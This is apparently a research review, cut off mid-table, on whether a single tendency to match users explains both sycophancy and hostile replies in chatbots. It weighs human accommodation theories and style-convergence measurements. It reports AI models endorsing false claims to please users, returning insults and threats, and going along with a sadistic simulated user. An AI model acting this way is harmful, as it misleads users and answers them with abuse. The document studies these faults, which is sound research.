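# Does one tendency to match the user explain both sycophancy and hostility in language models?

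## What is being claimed, and what would count against it?

Large language models are programs that write by predicting text piece by piece, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Researchers have documented that these chatbots sometimes agree with users who are wrong and sometimes answer abuse with abuse. Most studies examine only one of these faults. Whether the two have a common cause is an open question. If they do, a developer who trains one away might unintentionally change the other.

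Suppose a user writes excitedly that she has booked her flight to Sydney and can't wait to see Australia's capital. The chatbot answers that Sydney is a fantastic capital and she will adore it, although the capital is Canberra. A second user tells the chatbot that it is a useless heap of junk, and it answers that someone who can't write a clear question has no business calling anyone useless. The first reply copies the user's mood and her mistake, and the second copies the user's contempt.

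Those exchanges are invented, but real ones are similar. Most models will confirm that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, while a model trained to be warmer might start by calling coughing "an interesting response", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). In an example of hostility, linguists gave ChatGPT 4.0 the turns of real arguments over parking spaces, and it eventually produced swear words and threats, according to Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*.

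The matching hypothesis is that sycophancy and hostility in language models both result from one tendency to match the other speaker. Matching, or more formally convergence, means becoming more like the other speaker on some measurable feature. People do this too, and communication accommodation theory, a body of work in social psychology, describes when their speech becomes more similar and when it becomes less similar.

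Sycophancy means agreeing with the user, praising them or withholding criticism more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Researchers apply the word to quite different behaviours, from endorsing false claims to taking the user's side in a family quarrel. Returned hostility means replying to hostile language with hostile language.

A reply can match the user in style (wording, grammar and length), tone (warmth or hostility) or stance (what it claims or endorses). It can match on one and not the others, as when a doctor gently tells a frightened patient that the internet was wrong. Experiments can also separate them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed users' views with one that stayed neutral and, in two of the studies, one that argued back. All of them had identical instructions on tone, formatting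 and conversational style, so only the stance differed.

A tendency to match the user could arise at any of three stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text across a very large collection of documents. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to requests. In preference training, developers adjust it toward answers that human raters prefer, or that a reward model (a second program that predicts those ratings) scores highly. Pretraining is the most plausible source of a general matching tendency, because text tends to go on as it began. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, proposed this as the reason models take on the style of a conversation, and found that instruction-tuned models generally did so less than models that had only been pretrained. Their evidence covers only style. They also suspected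 that the mechanism differs a good deal from the human one, since models lack the social goals that lead people to adapt to each other.

### A form of the hypothesis that can fail

"Models mirror their users" is too loose to test. A simple formula makes it tighter. On each feature,

reply = (1 − a) × default + a × user's value

The default is the value of a feature in the model's replies when the user gives it nothing to match, and a is the strength of matching. The model ignores the user on that feature when a = 0 and copies the user when a = 1. It diverges from the user when a is negative and overshoots when a is above 1.

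Suppose tone is measured from −1 (hostile) to +1 (warm), and a model has a default of 0.6 and a matching strength of a = 0.5. A user at 0.9 gets a reply at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, and a user at −0.8 gets one at 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The friendly user has moved the model by 0.15 and the hostile user by 0.7. The same strength of matching is therefore nearly invisible with pleasant people and conspicuous with unpleasant ones, purely because the default is warm. But a reply at −0.1 is curt and hardly abusive, so moderate matching does not produce a chatbot that swears at people. The model would match this user's −0.8 only if a were 1.

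The same formula applies to stance. Suppose a scale runs from −1 (rejects a false claim) to +1 (endorses it), and the model's default is −0.8, a fairly firm correction. If the user is sure of the claim, they are at +1. With a = 0.5, the reply lands at 0.1, which in practice is a hedge. Models do hedge like this. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared what seven models concluded about a user's conduct when asked independently with what they told the user, and models that had judged the user in the wrong often left that judgment out of the reply. Halfway matching would produce that pattern, but so would tact, and the formula alone is not enough to tell which is responsible.

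Each feature has its own a, so a model could have a high a for wording and an a of zero for opinions. The strong version of the matching hypothesis adds that the a's for tone and stance share a cause, and therefore rise and fall together across different models, across stages of training, and when someone alters a model. A weaker version, that each behaviour taken alone looks something like mirroring, is easier to defend but has few implications.

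To measure a, one has to change the user's stance or tone and see whether the reply changes. A warm reply to a warm user is not evidence of matching, because a model with a default of 0.75 and a = 0 gives exactly the reply in the example. For stance, one can describe the same quarrel to the model twice, each time as a different party to it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls siding with the user both times moral sycophancy, and treats it as the clearest sign of "excessive accommodation", since the two verdicts cannot both be right. For tone, one can make the same request in friendly and then in abusive wording.

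A fair test also has to set the default from replies to neutral messages and then keep it fixed. Otherwise, a defender of the hypothesis could explain a calm reply to an abusive user by saying that the model has a special default for abusive users, and the formula would fit any reply.

Several results would count against the hypothesis. A model might readily adopt hostile users' false beliefs but reply to them as warmly as to anyone else. The models that agree most with friendly users might be no more likely than others to insult hostile ones. The most damaging result would be if a developer sharply reduced a model's sycophancy and it still returned as much hostility as before. Correlation between models is weaker evidence in either direction, because a careful company probably trains against both faults, with separate data for each, so its models would score low on both even without a shared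 cause.

### Three rivals

Under the approval hypothesis, the model does what wins approval, so it should appease a hostile user rather than hit back. The proposed mechanism is training on human preferences. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) describes Anthropic research on how human feedback can encourage sycophancy, in which assistants sometimes replaced an accurate answer with an inaccurate one when the user questioned it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) observes that people value truthfulness in principle, but the preferences they express can also reward agreement. However, the approval that shaped the model came from raters, and a rater reading someone else's quarrel may well like a chatbot that stands its ground. The hypothesis therefore predicts appeasement only if raters rewarded it.

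Under the warmth-scale hypothesis, sycophancy and harshness are opposite ends of one scale, and a model's place on it can shift regardless of the user's tone. The evidence for the warm half is decent. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the study behind the coughing example, warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief along with the question. Most of the increase appeared even when the user had stated no belief for the model to match, which the matching hypothesis doesn't easily explain. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that models playing more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine of thirteen cases, though one model, GPT-OSS 20B, showed the opposite tendency.

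The evidence that this tendency also explains hostility is weaker. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) produced its examples by having a model rewrite a neutral answer to be either more complimentary or "less sycophantic". The prompt defined "less sycophantic" as more dismissive of the request and more critical of the user, although a courteous correction is also less sycophantic without being dismissive. Because the data was built with flattery and hostility at opposite ends of a single scale, finding such a scale afterwards proves little.

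The remaining hypothesis, separate causes, is that the two behaviours have different causes and only look alike from outside. Research on sycophancy alone gives it some indirect support. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) followed a user's stated opinion through a model and found a small set of internal components whose removal substantially reduced agreement while leaving factual accuracy largely intact. However, the mechanism could differ depending on the form of the user's influence. If agreement alone has more than one mechanism, a single mechanism for both agreement and insults looks less likely, though the two could still share an earlier cause.

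Three kinds of user help to tell the four apart. The first is friendly and wrong, like the traveller to Sydney. The second is hostile and wrong about something other than the model ("any idiot knows Sydney is the capital"). The third attacks the model itself.

| Hypothesis | Friendly user who is wrong | Hostile user who is wrong | Hostile user who attacks the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Warm reply that agrees | Rude reply that agrees | Rude reply; whether it accepts the insult is unclear |
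| Approval | Warm reply that agrees | Soothing reply that agrees | Apology that accepts the insult |
| Warmth scale | A warm model agrees, a cold one corrects | The same: warm and agreeing, or cold and correcting | A warm model soothes, a cold one is harsh |
| Separate causes | May agree | May agree and may be rude, neither predicting the other | May insult back, at a rate unrelated to how often it agrees with friendly errors |

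The traveller to Sydney is nearly useless as a test, since every hypothesis is consistent with the chatbot agreeing with her. Unfortunately, she resembles the users in much sycophancy research, who politely state a mistaken view. The rude user who is wrong about geography is far more informative. Only the matching hypothesis predicts that the chatbot will snap at him and also tell him he is right. Polite agreement would favour the approval hypothesis. A cold correction would fit the warmth scale and count against the matching hypothesis, because the chatbot would have matched his tone but not his opinion.

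### When the user attacks the model

The blank in the matching row is a difficulty for the hypothesis, which ties together two kinds of matching that can call for opposite replies. Suppose the user writes "you are stupid". The obvious way to match his hostile tone is to insult him back, which rejects his claim. To match his stance, the model has to accept that it is stupid, and the obvious way to do that is to apologise, which abandons his tone.

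If a user writes "you are stupid" and the model repeats it word for word, the model has matched the user's style and tone exactly but contradicted him, because "you" now refers to the user. A tendency to continue text in the same style and tone could produce that reply without any policy about agreement.

When a user calls the model a worthless machine, the model could seem to match both tone and stance by agreeing and abusing itself in the user's own language. Whether the tone matches depends on what "tone" means, which the definition has so far left open. It matches if tone means the harshness of the words, but not if tone means warmth or hostility toward the other speaker, because the model isn't attacking the user. The second meaning suits returned hostility better, since people worry that a combative chatbot will attack them. But under that meaning the hypothesis makes no firm prediction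 about stance when the user attacks the model, and its supporters shouldn't count both grovelling and retaliation as successes. It is sensible to score tone and stance separately in these cases, and to give more weight to cases where a hostile user is wrong about something other than the model.

Models can also respond in ways that the table leaves out. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in conversations that began with a neutral request and escalated to sustained personal abuse, while the task stayed harmless. By the end, some replies ended the conversation and others withdrew but offered to resume, while GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 mostly kept working. Withdrawing neither matches the user's hostility nor appeases them. It looks more like a response that developers trained specifically for abuse, which would favour separate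 causes for sycophancy and hostility, though the study was not designed to find out why models differ. The study also did not measure how often models returned insults, because its coding scheme had no category for them.

### Who has linked the two behaviours

An informal version of the claim had appeared by February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was alarming its first users. That month the writer Dan Sinker described long conversations with such a bot as a hall of mirrors: "If you start getting testy, it gets testy." Microsoft gave a similar account in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, which said that Bing sometimes picked up the tone of the user's questions and so slipped into a style its designers had not intended. Both remarks concern tone, not agreement with false claims.

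Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, came closer to connecting them. He suggested that a language model's apparent intelligence may mirror the interviewer's (Sejnowski, 2022). The Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023) extends the idea to the user's persona and opinions, and adds that emotional input draws emotional answers, so the idea covers both stance and tone. The evidence is slight. In Sejnowski's best-known example, GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, was asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel and gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. The model accepted a false premise, but Sejnowski did not believe that premise, so the example doesn't show the model reflecting his opinion. He offered no measure of how strongly models match their users and no account of insults.

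More recent academic work tends to accept only the half of the hypothesis about sycophancy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, define sycophancy as a broad class of mirroring behaviours and treat style matching and emotional contagion as related forms. They don't discuss hostility, and their definition would not easily cover it, because one of their two kinds of sycophancy is mirroring the user's positive self-image, which an insult does not do.

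The other half comes from Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper, the linguists who studied the parking disputes. On their account, developers train a chatbot both to behave morally and to imitate people, and these aims conflict because people often answer rudeness with rudeness. This claim differs from the matching hypothesis, although under both a model would hit back at an insult. A model that imitates human replies would also often correct a false statement, because people often correct one another, while a model that converges on the other speaker could agree with it.

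People who write training recipes have warned against both faults in the same set of instructions. The prompt printed in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) asks for replies that acknowledge tension "without mirroring hostility" and, in a separate requirement, for replies that avoid sycophantic agreement with unsafe or manipulative framing. It offers no theory of how the two faults are related.

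Nobody appears to have published a defense of the strong version. The closest thing to one is an April 2026 blog post by an independent researcher, *Trait Vectors and Tonal Mimicry in Multi-Turn Conversations*, which uses "sycophancy" for both agreeing with a user's opinions and adopting the user's tone. The author tracked the internal activity of one small model, Qwen3-14B, while a simulated user grew steadily more cheerful, cynical, depressed or sadistic. The model adopted the cheerful and cynical tones. It responded to the depressed user with care, and it went along with the sadistic user until he talked about acting on his wishes, when it objected. A single tendency to match tone does not explain these results, and the author suggests that the model's trained character competes with its tendency to mirror. The author did not assign any of the simulated users to insult the model.

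## What is known about why people match each other, in friendship and in quarrels?

Communication accommodation theory is the best-known account of how people match each other in conversation, so it is the obvious place to look for support for the matching hypothesis. The social psychologist Howard Giles began it in 1973 with work on how speakers shift their accents and switch between languages (Giles and Ogay, 2007, *Communication Accommodation Theory*). Researchers at the time treated such variation as noise, according to *Language, Communication, and Intergroup Relations*, a book celebrating Giles's work, and Giles set out to explain it.

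The theory's basic terms fit the formula in the previous section. Suppose a woman who usually speaks 50 words a minute meets someone who speaks 100. If she speeds up to 100, she has converged fully and a = 1. If she speeds up to 75, she has converged partially and a = 0.5. Staying at 50 is maintenance, with a = 0, and slowing down is divergence, with a below 0. The figures for convergence come from *Communication, context, and consequence*, a 1991 survey of the field by Giles, Coupland and Coupland. The survey also covers overshooting, or hyperconvergence, where a is above 1.

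By then, researchers had found that people converge in length of utterances, speech rate, pauses, posture, jokes and how much they reveal about themselves. In one study, a travel agent's pronunciation shifted toward that of her various clients. Opinions appear only once in the survey's list of features, and most of the other entries concern sound, timing or movement. The evidence for the theory is therefore mainly about style, whereas the most worrying kind of sycophancy, agreeing with false claims, concerns stance.

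### Why people converge

The motive that accommodation theorists discuss most is the desire for approval. People tend to like those who resemble them, so sounding like someone is a way to be liked. Much of the evidence for this motive is indirect. In one experiment that Giles and colleagues describe, slow and fast talkers were more willing to do a favour for a man who spoke at their own speed. This shows that matching has social benefits, and Giles and colleagues admit that they infer the motive largely from such effects. Another study provides somewhat better evidence, because it found that people who scored higher on a need for social approval shifted their loudness and pauses further towards their partner's.

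People also match each other for reasons besides winning approval. Salespeople in Taiwan converged more toward customers than customers did toward them, and foremen in Quebec converged more toward managers than toward workers. A salesperson might want the sale and care little about being liked, and Giles and colleagues accept that practical goals sometimes explain convergence better than approval does. People who talk alike also find each other easier to understand.

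People match each other partly because they want approval, so the matching hypothesis and the approval hypothesis can both be true when the other person is friendly. They make different predictions when matching would lose the speaker approval, as it usually would when the other person is hostile.

The recent version of the theory keeps these motives but puts more weight on what the listener wants. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) sets out five of the theory's eleven principles, which Giles, Edwards and Walther had refined in 2023. People have expectations about how much accommodation is appropriate, and how far they adjust depends on their motives and ability. They tend to converge when they want to reduce social distance and diverge when they want to increase it. Accommodation improves rapport and understanding when it is well judged and harms them when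 it is badly judged.

Over-accommodation is adjustment that goes further than the listener would like. For instance, some nurses used baby talk with elderly people in institutions, whatever their abilities. Residents who could look after themselves found it demeaning, although some of the frailer ones found it comforting. Over-accommodation differs from sycophancy because it depends on the listener's reaction. If a chatbot tells a user that her weak business plan is brilliant and she loves hearing it, the chatbot has been sycophantic but has not over-accommodated her. Giles and Gardikiotis cite a 2023 study in which people rated social robots that over-accommodated more favourably than robots that adjusted too little. If the people who rate chatbot answers have the same preference, preference training would push models toward too much accommodation.

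### Where accommodation theory puts an insult

Divergence is the less studied half of the theory. In a classic 1977 experiment, Richard Bourhis and Giles studied Welsh people who valued their national identity and were learning Welsh in a language laboratory. A very English-sounding speaker asked them survey questions in English, and at one point called Welsh a "dying language with a dismal future". The learners replied in broader Welsh accents than they used for a neutral question. Some added Welsh words, and one woman stayed silent for a while before quietly conjugating a rude verb into the microphone.

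A later study did something similar with Flemish students in Belgium. A French-speaking Belgian asked them a demeaning question in English. About half of the students switched to Flemish in reply, but only when the experimenter had drawn attention to the two language groups and the students knew from the start that the speaker was hostile to Flemish aims. In a follow-up, the speaker asked the question in French, and nearly all of the students switched to Flemish.

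The follow-up is a good model for a returned insult. When the speaker switched to his own language, the students switched to theirs, copying his move but distancing themselves from him. Someone who answers "you idiot" with "you're the idiot" likewise copies the other person's wording and tone while pushing them away.

Accommodation theory classes this as divergence. Giles and colleagues suggest that divergent strategies form a hierarchy, from stressing a few features of one's accent, through switching languages and abrasive humour, to verbal abuse and breaking off the conversation. Some of the models in Guey and colleagues' abuse tests also broke off the conversation. On this account, doing so is similar in kind to swearing back, although it looks far more civil.

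Accommodation theory therefore gives the matching hypothesis less support than the theory's vocabulary suggests. It describes a general capacity to adjust to other people, but it traces flattery to a wish to come closer and retaliation to a wish to get away. A language model may well copy the form of human speech without having either wish, as a supporter of the hypothesis could reply, but then the human motives can't count as evidence for the hypothesis.

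The theory also gives good reasons not to infer a motive from a measurement of convergence. In Montreal in the 1970s, some French Canadian shoppers used fluent English to ask English-speaking shop assistants for a French-speaking one. They matched the assistant's language while rejecting the assistant. Someone can also overshoot the other person's way of speaking as a rebuke. A man teased by an old school friend for having become posh might answer in a broader local dialect than the friend's, to show that he belongs there more than the friend does.

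People can also try to match each other and end up sounding less alike. Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire found in 1982 that people shifted toward how they believed their partner spoke. A low-status speaker sped up and a high-status speaker slowed down, each trying to match the other, but they had sounded alike to begin with, so they ended up further apart. Anyone who measured only their speech would have called it divergence. Fowler, Gasiorek and Giles (2025) point out in *Communication accommodation theory in quantitative research* that researchers have also measured the theory's core concepts inconsistently. Two studies that both report "accommodation" may therefore not have found the same thing.

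### Theories that do cover hostility

Jonathan Culpeper and Vittorio Tantucci have proposed a principle of (im)politeness reciprocity, which says that people are under pressure to match the politeness or impoliteness they perceive or expect from others. They compare it to a balance of payments. A polite request creates a credit, which a polite reply can repay, and an insult creates a debit, which a counter-insult can settle. People who return an insult usually feel entitled to do so, and Culpeper and Tantucci think the pressure is mainly moral, which makes it quite different from a wish for approval.

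Of the human theories, reciprocity of politeness and impoliteness is the closest to the matching hypothesis on tone, since one rule covers both kindness and abuse. Culpeper and Tantucci (2021), in *The principle of (im)politeness reciprocity*, tested this rule on requests and their replies, using informants and collections of recorded language. Matching was by far the most common pattern, and people saw mismatches as clear deviations. Culpeper, Tantucci and Field (2025), in *Impoliteness reciprocity online*, conceded that there had been little evidence that impoliteness draws impoliteness, and compared carefully matched sets of online and face-to-face exchanges. They found that the principle applied as well to impoliteness as to politeness in both settings, though online quarrels escalated differently and third parties played a different role in them.

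The principle has exceptions. Powerful people have some freedom not to return politeness, and a person can respond to an insult by taking the moral high ground. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, their paper on the parking disputes, Tantucci and Culpeper argue that this refusal is meaningful because people expect a counter-insult. This is reasonable, but it makes the principle hard to refute, since both matching and not matching can count in its favour. Testing the principle therefore depends on how often people match each other.

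It also doesn't predict sycophancy about facts. The same paper's example of reciprocity is answering "you stupid idiot" with "no, you stupid idiot", which returns the tone but rejects the claim. Similarly, a courteous correction reciprocates a courteous question as well as courteous agreement does. The principle calls for a friendly reply to the traveller who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital, but not a false one. It could explain why a chatbot returns a compliment, but not why it would endorse a mistake.

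Judee Burgoon, a communication researcher, developed a theory that predicts when people will reciprocate and when they will compensate. People reciprocate when they answer warmth with warmth or coldness with coldness, and compensate when they respond with the opposite, such as lowering their voice because the other person is shouting. In *Adaptation in Dyadic Interaction*, Burgoon, Dillman and Stern complained that researchers had held the field back by failing to distinguish these patterns from matching and convergence.

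In Burgoon's interaction adaptation theory, each person enters a conversation with requirements (what they need), expectations (what they think will happen) and desires (what they would like). Together these form an "interaction position", an overall standard for how the other person should behave. People reciprocate behaviour that roughly meets or exceeds this standard. If the behaviour is clearly worse, they compensate or keep behaving as before, in the hope of something better. The theory therefore predicts that someone who hopes for a pleasant conversation but meets with rudeness will stay pleasant, at least at first.

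Floyd and Burgoon (1999), in *Reacting to nonverbal expressions of liking*, tested this by pairing 96 adults with strangers who were working for the experimenters. They led each participant to expect that the stranger would like or dislike them, and separately to want to be liked or disliked. The stranger then acted as if they liked or disliked the participant. Participants who wanted to be liked acted as if they liked the stranger, and those who wanted to be disliked acted coldly, largely regardless of what the stranger did. In the formula, a was close to zero, and the participants' desires set the default. Two people who both hope to be liked would therefore appear to match each other even though neither was responding to the other.

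By contrast, another experiment from the same year, Le Poire and Yoshimura's (1999) *The effects of expectancies and actual communication on nonverbal adaptation*, found that the partner's actual behaviour best predicted how people adapted. The results could differ because this experiment varied how involved the partner was in the conversation, rather than how much the partner seemed to like the participant. People may match how engaged someone is more readily than they match affection or dislike.

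### Do people who return warmth also return hostility?

If a single tendency caused both friendly and hostile matching, the people who do most of one should do most of the other. Research on marriage suggests the reverse. *To Match or Not to Match* (Floyd, 1999) summarises evidence that satisfied couples are more likely than distressed couples to return each other's positive feelings and less likely to return negative ones. This counts against the strong version of the matching hypothesis and fits better with a general level of goodwill, which makes people generous with praise and slow to take offence. However, satisfied and distressed couples differ in many other ways, and spouses have a history together that a chatbot and its user often lack.

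Floyd also noticed that most older studies of matching recorded naturally occurring behaviour, often between strangers, who are generally pleasant to each other, so the participants rarely had any real hostility to match. Sycophancy research that relies on polite users has the same gap. To address this, Floyd studied 48 pairs of students. One student in each pair behaved either very positively or very negatively. Some of their partners had instructions to mirror that student's posture and movements, while others did the opposite. Floyd predicted that matching would signal closeness when the behaviour was positive, and that refusing to match would signal closeness when it was negative. The results partly supported this prediction for how much closeness the second student thought they had conveyed, but the combination of behaviour and matching made no difference to how close the first student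 actually felt.

Some evidence suggests that compensating for hostility works better than returning it. Floyd cites a 1990 experiment in which people who compensated for a partner's antagonism were more persuasive than people who matched it. In *Which verbal de-escalation strategies are most effective for bystanders in online conflicts?* (2025), 84 people read about verbal aggression on social media and judged possible replies by bystanders. They thought replies with words like "maybe" and "could", which diverge from the aggressor's style, would be the most calming. Because they were guessing about imagined aggressors, their judgments are better evidence of what people approve of than of what calms anyone down. The judgments still make it plausible that people who rate chatbots would often reward a calm answer to abuse, as the approval hypothesis requires.

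### One rule about warmth

The interpersonal circumplex, a circular map of how people behave toward each other, is the theory best placed to explain both flattery and retaliation with one rule. The psychologist Timothy Leary set out an influential version in 1957. *Interpersonal Complementarity* (Larizza Savas, 1994) explains that it arranges sixteen interpersonal styles around a circle, each a blend of two independent dimensions. One dimension runs from hostile to friendly and the other from submissive to dominant. Later theorists added a principle of complementarity, under which people invite similar behaviour on the first dimension and opposite behaviour on the second. Warmth draws warmth and coldness draws coldness, but dominance and submission draw each other.

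Under the rule about warmth alone, a chatbot would be effusive with friendly users and hostile to rude ones. In the formula, a is positive for warmth whatever the user is like. This differs from the warmth-scale hypothesis, in which the model's own warmth can shift without the user doing anything. Explaining why a chatbot agrees with a false claim also requires the rule about dominance, for which a is negative. A user who asserts something confidently takes the dominant position, and the complementary response is to defer.

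Applying both rules to users who believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia gives four predictions.

| The user's manner | Complementary reply | What it might sound like |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and sure | Warm and yielding | Yes, and what a lovely capital it is! |
| Warm and unsure | Warm and firm | It's actually Canberra, but lots of people think that. |
| Cold and sure | Cold and yielding | Fine. Sydney, then. |
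| Cold and unsure | Cold and firm | No, it's Canberra. You could have looked it up. |

In the third row, the circumplex and the matching hypothesis both predict a rude reply that agrees with the user, but for different reasons. Under the circumplex, the model gives way because the user is domineering, and it would do so even if it had no tendency to adopt other people's opinions.

The two explanations predict different replies to unsure users. Under the matching hypothesis, a user who hesitantly suggests Sydney still pulls the model toward Sydney, but less strongly than a confident user does. With a default of −0.8 and a = 0.5, as before, a user at 0.2 gets a reply at −0.3, which is a softer correction than the default. Under the circumplex, a hesitant user invites the model to take charge, so the model should correct them more firmly than it would a neutral user.

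The circumplex does not easily explain retaliation, though. An insult is cold and dominant, so the complementary reply is cold and submissive, like sulking. A counter-insult is cold and dominant instead. The rule that dominance draws submission can explain why a model agrees with a confident, friendly user, but it also implies that the model would submit to a hostile one. Explaining both sycophancy about facts and full retaliation in the same model would take a second rule, that the model yields to friendly users and competes with hostile ones. Adding it loses much of the simplicity that made the circumplex attractive.

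The evidence that people follow the rule about warmth is also uneven. In a thesis on friendliness and hostility in relationships, Harrison (2001) compared participants' ratings of themselves with their ratings of their partners, and found complementarity among friendly participants but not hostile ones. When Harrison compared the two partners' ratings of themselves, the results were inconsistent and varied by gender. These findings don't support the hostile half of the rule, though ratings of personality could easily miss what happens from one remark to the next.

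### Matching without a motive

The explanations so far depend on what people want or feel they owe each other. A language model may have nothing comparable, so the most relevant human evidence is perhaps that people match each other automatically. Pardo, Pellegrino and colleagues (2022) contrast accommodation theory, which explains matching by social causes, with the interactive alignment model. In that model, people use shared mental machinery to understand speech and to produce it, so a word or structure they have just heard becomes easier to use. Through this effect, called priming, people can match each other without wishing to please anyone.

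Matching can be studied in function words, the small words such as pronouns, articles, prepositions and conjunctions that hold sentences together and that speakers rarely choose deliberately. In *Linguistic style matching in social interaction* (2002), Kate Niederhoffer and James Pennebaker studied pairs of students in online chats, and President Nixon's taped Watergate conversations with his aides. People matched each other's use of words both across whole conversations and from one turn to the next. The amount of matching was unrelated to how well the participants or outside judges thought the conversation had gone. Niederhoffer and Pennebaker concluded that matching reflects engagement rather than rapport, which would explain why people also match each other in heated arguments, where they pay close attention to someone they are angry with.

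Adversarial settings give similar results. When the Nixon aide John Dean testified before the Senate, the formality of his vocabulary shifted toward that of each senator who questioned him, according to a 1988 study cited by Giles and colleagues. In a 2008 study of nine hostage negotiations, Paul Taylor and Sally Thomas found more overall matching between police and hostage takers in the successful ones. In the unsuccessful ones, matching continued but swung sharply up and down. Cooperation therefore seems to affect at least how steady the matching is, but nine negotiations are too few to say much more.

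Film dialogue removes the social motive for matching almost entirely, because the characters have no real wishes and the writer gains no approval from them. Yet in *Chameleons in Imagined Conversations* (2011), Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lillian Lee found significant matching across many types of function word in a large collection of film scripts. For each type, they measured how much more often a character used it when replying to a line that contained it than when replying in general. For example, if a character uses articles in 60% of all replies to someone but in 65% of replies to lines with an article, the score is 5 percentage points. Subtracting the general rate accounts for the character's own habits, much as a fair test of a chatbot subtracts its default.

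Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee suggested that matching may have become a reflex when people produce language. Scriptwriters might also be good at noticing how people talk, and reproduce the pattern without having the reflex themselves. Either explanation supports the matching hypothesis to some extent, because a program trained on written dialogue will be exposed to matching whether or not anyone in the dialogue wanted approval. But this evidence concerns articles and pronouns. A character can echo another's small words while calling him a liar, so such a reflex could affect the wording of both compliments and insults without determining which one a character says.

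## How strongly do language models take on their users' style?

Language models learn from text in which people echo one another, so we should expect at least some matching in their replies. Researchers have found it on most of the style features they have checked. Its strength is harder to determine because message length and topic also affect the usual measures.

### A measure of matching

The score that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee computed for film characters has a simple formula. If A says something and B replies, then for a feature t, such as negation,

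Conv(B to A, t) = P(B uses t, given that A just did) − P(B uses t)

If a chatbot uses negation in 60% of its replies to messages that contain it, and in 40% of its replies overall, its score is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. A score of zero means that the user's use of negation makes no difference to the chatbot's, and a negative score means that the chatbot uses negation less often when the user has used it.

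Conv is related to the matching strength a, but it is usually smaller. For a feature that a message either has or lacks, a is the difference between B's rate after A has used the feature and B's rate after A has not. Conv subtracts B's overall rate instead, which already includes the replies that follow A's use of the feature. If q is the share of A's messages that contain the feature, then

Conv = (1 − q) × a

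If half of the messages in the example contain negation, the chatbot must use negation in 20% of its replies to the other half to reach 40% overall. So a = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, twice the Conv score. If 95% of the messages contained negation, Conv could not exceed 0.05 even if the chatbot copied perfectly. A low Conv score for a very common kind of word therefore doesn't prove that matching is weak.

### Models in other people's conversations

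The best-controlled evidence comes from Blevins and colleagues, who tested sixteen models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families on existing conversations between people. Each model had a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. The conversations were everyday dialogues by learners of English, film scripts and radio interviews. After five turns of the original, the model took over one speaker's lines. Blevins and colleagues compared the model's lines with the original speaker's lines at the same points, and with random lines from the same collection.

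The random lines provide a baseline, since any two lines of English have something in common. Across the 48 combinations of model and collection, the models clearly exceeded that baseline in 85% of cases for repeated vocabulary and in every case for repeated proper nouns. In 79% of cases, they also repeated significantly more of the previous turn's vocabulary than the original human speaker did. They matched the previous turn's length better than the human did in 62.5% of cases, but that figure may be unreliable. For each of the sixteen models, the published tables give the same length score, to five decimal places, for the film scripts and the radio interviews, which looks like a copying error.

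Instruction-tuned models mostly matched the user less than pretrained models did. In the everyday dialogues, about 76% of the words in the human-written lines had not appeared in the previous turn. The figure was 66–69% for pretrained models and 70–76% for instruction-tuned models, so the instruction-tuned models were closer to people. However, they repeated more proper nouns, scoring 3.7–6.7% on that overlap measure in the same dialogues, compared with 1.4–2.2% for pretrained models and 1.5% for people. An assistant that restates a request before answering it would produce this pattern, but Blevins and colleagues did not test that explanation.

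The scores for function words partly reflect how often a model uses those words by default, as well as how closely it matches the previous speaker. Two lines that both lack a quantifier, such as "some" or "many", count as similar. The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers than people did, by about the same margin whether or not the previous speaker had used one, and this raised its matching score. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma model used more conjunctions by default than people did, which lowered its score.

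Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, tried to separate the two for grammar, using the same models' lines from the everyday dialogues. A parser broke each line into grammatical rules (for example, that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase), and Eberstadt counted how many of the previous turn's rules each reply reused. In all eight pairs, the instruction-tuned model reused more rules than its pretrained counterpart, but its replies also contained more rules in total, so they overlapped more even with unrelated lines from other conversations. Among replies with the same number of rules, the odds of a tuned model reusing a given rule were about 40% lower. Tuning itself affects reply size, so this comparison does not isolate a cause, but it suggests that tuning weakens the tendency to reuse the previous speaker's grammar.

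Blevins and colleagues also found that, on most measures, the first line a model wrote resembled the earlier lines of the person it was replacing more than it resembled the other person's. The same was true of the human lines. The models seem to have been continuing the whole conversation, including their own side of it, rather than only converging on the other speaker. In an ordinary chat, the earlier lines on the model's side are its own, so the same tendency would help preserve its default style.

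### Real conversations with ChatGPT

In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) applied the Conv measure to WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. For comparison, she also scored two collections of conversations between people, one of everyday dialogues and one of technical support for the Ubuntu operating system. The function-word score is an average over nine categories, and the noun score is an average over 100 common nouns.

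| Who is matching whom (English) | Function words | Nouns | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT matching its users | .068 | .442 | .213 |
| Users matching ChatGPT | .035 | .141 | .081 |
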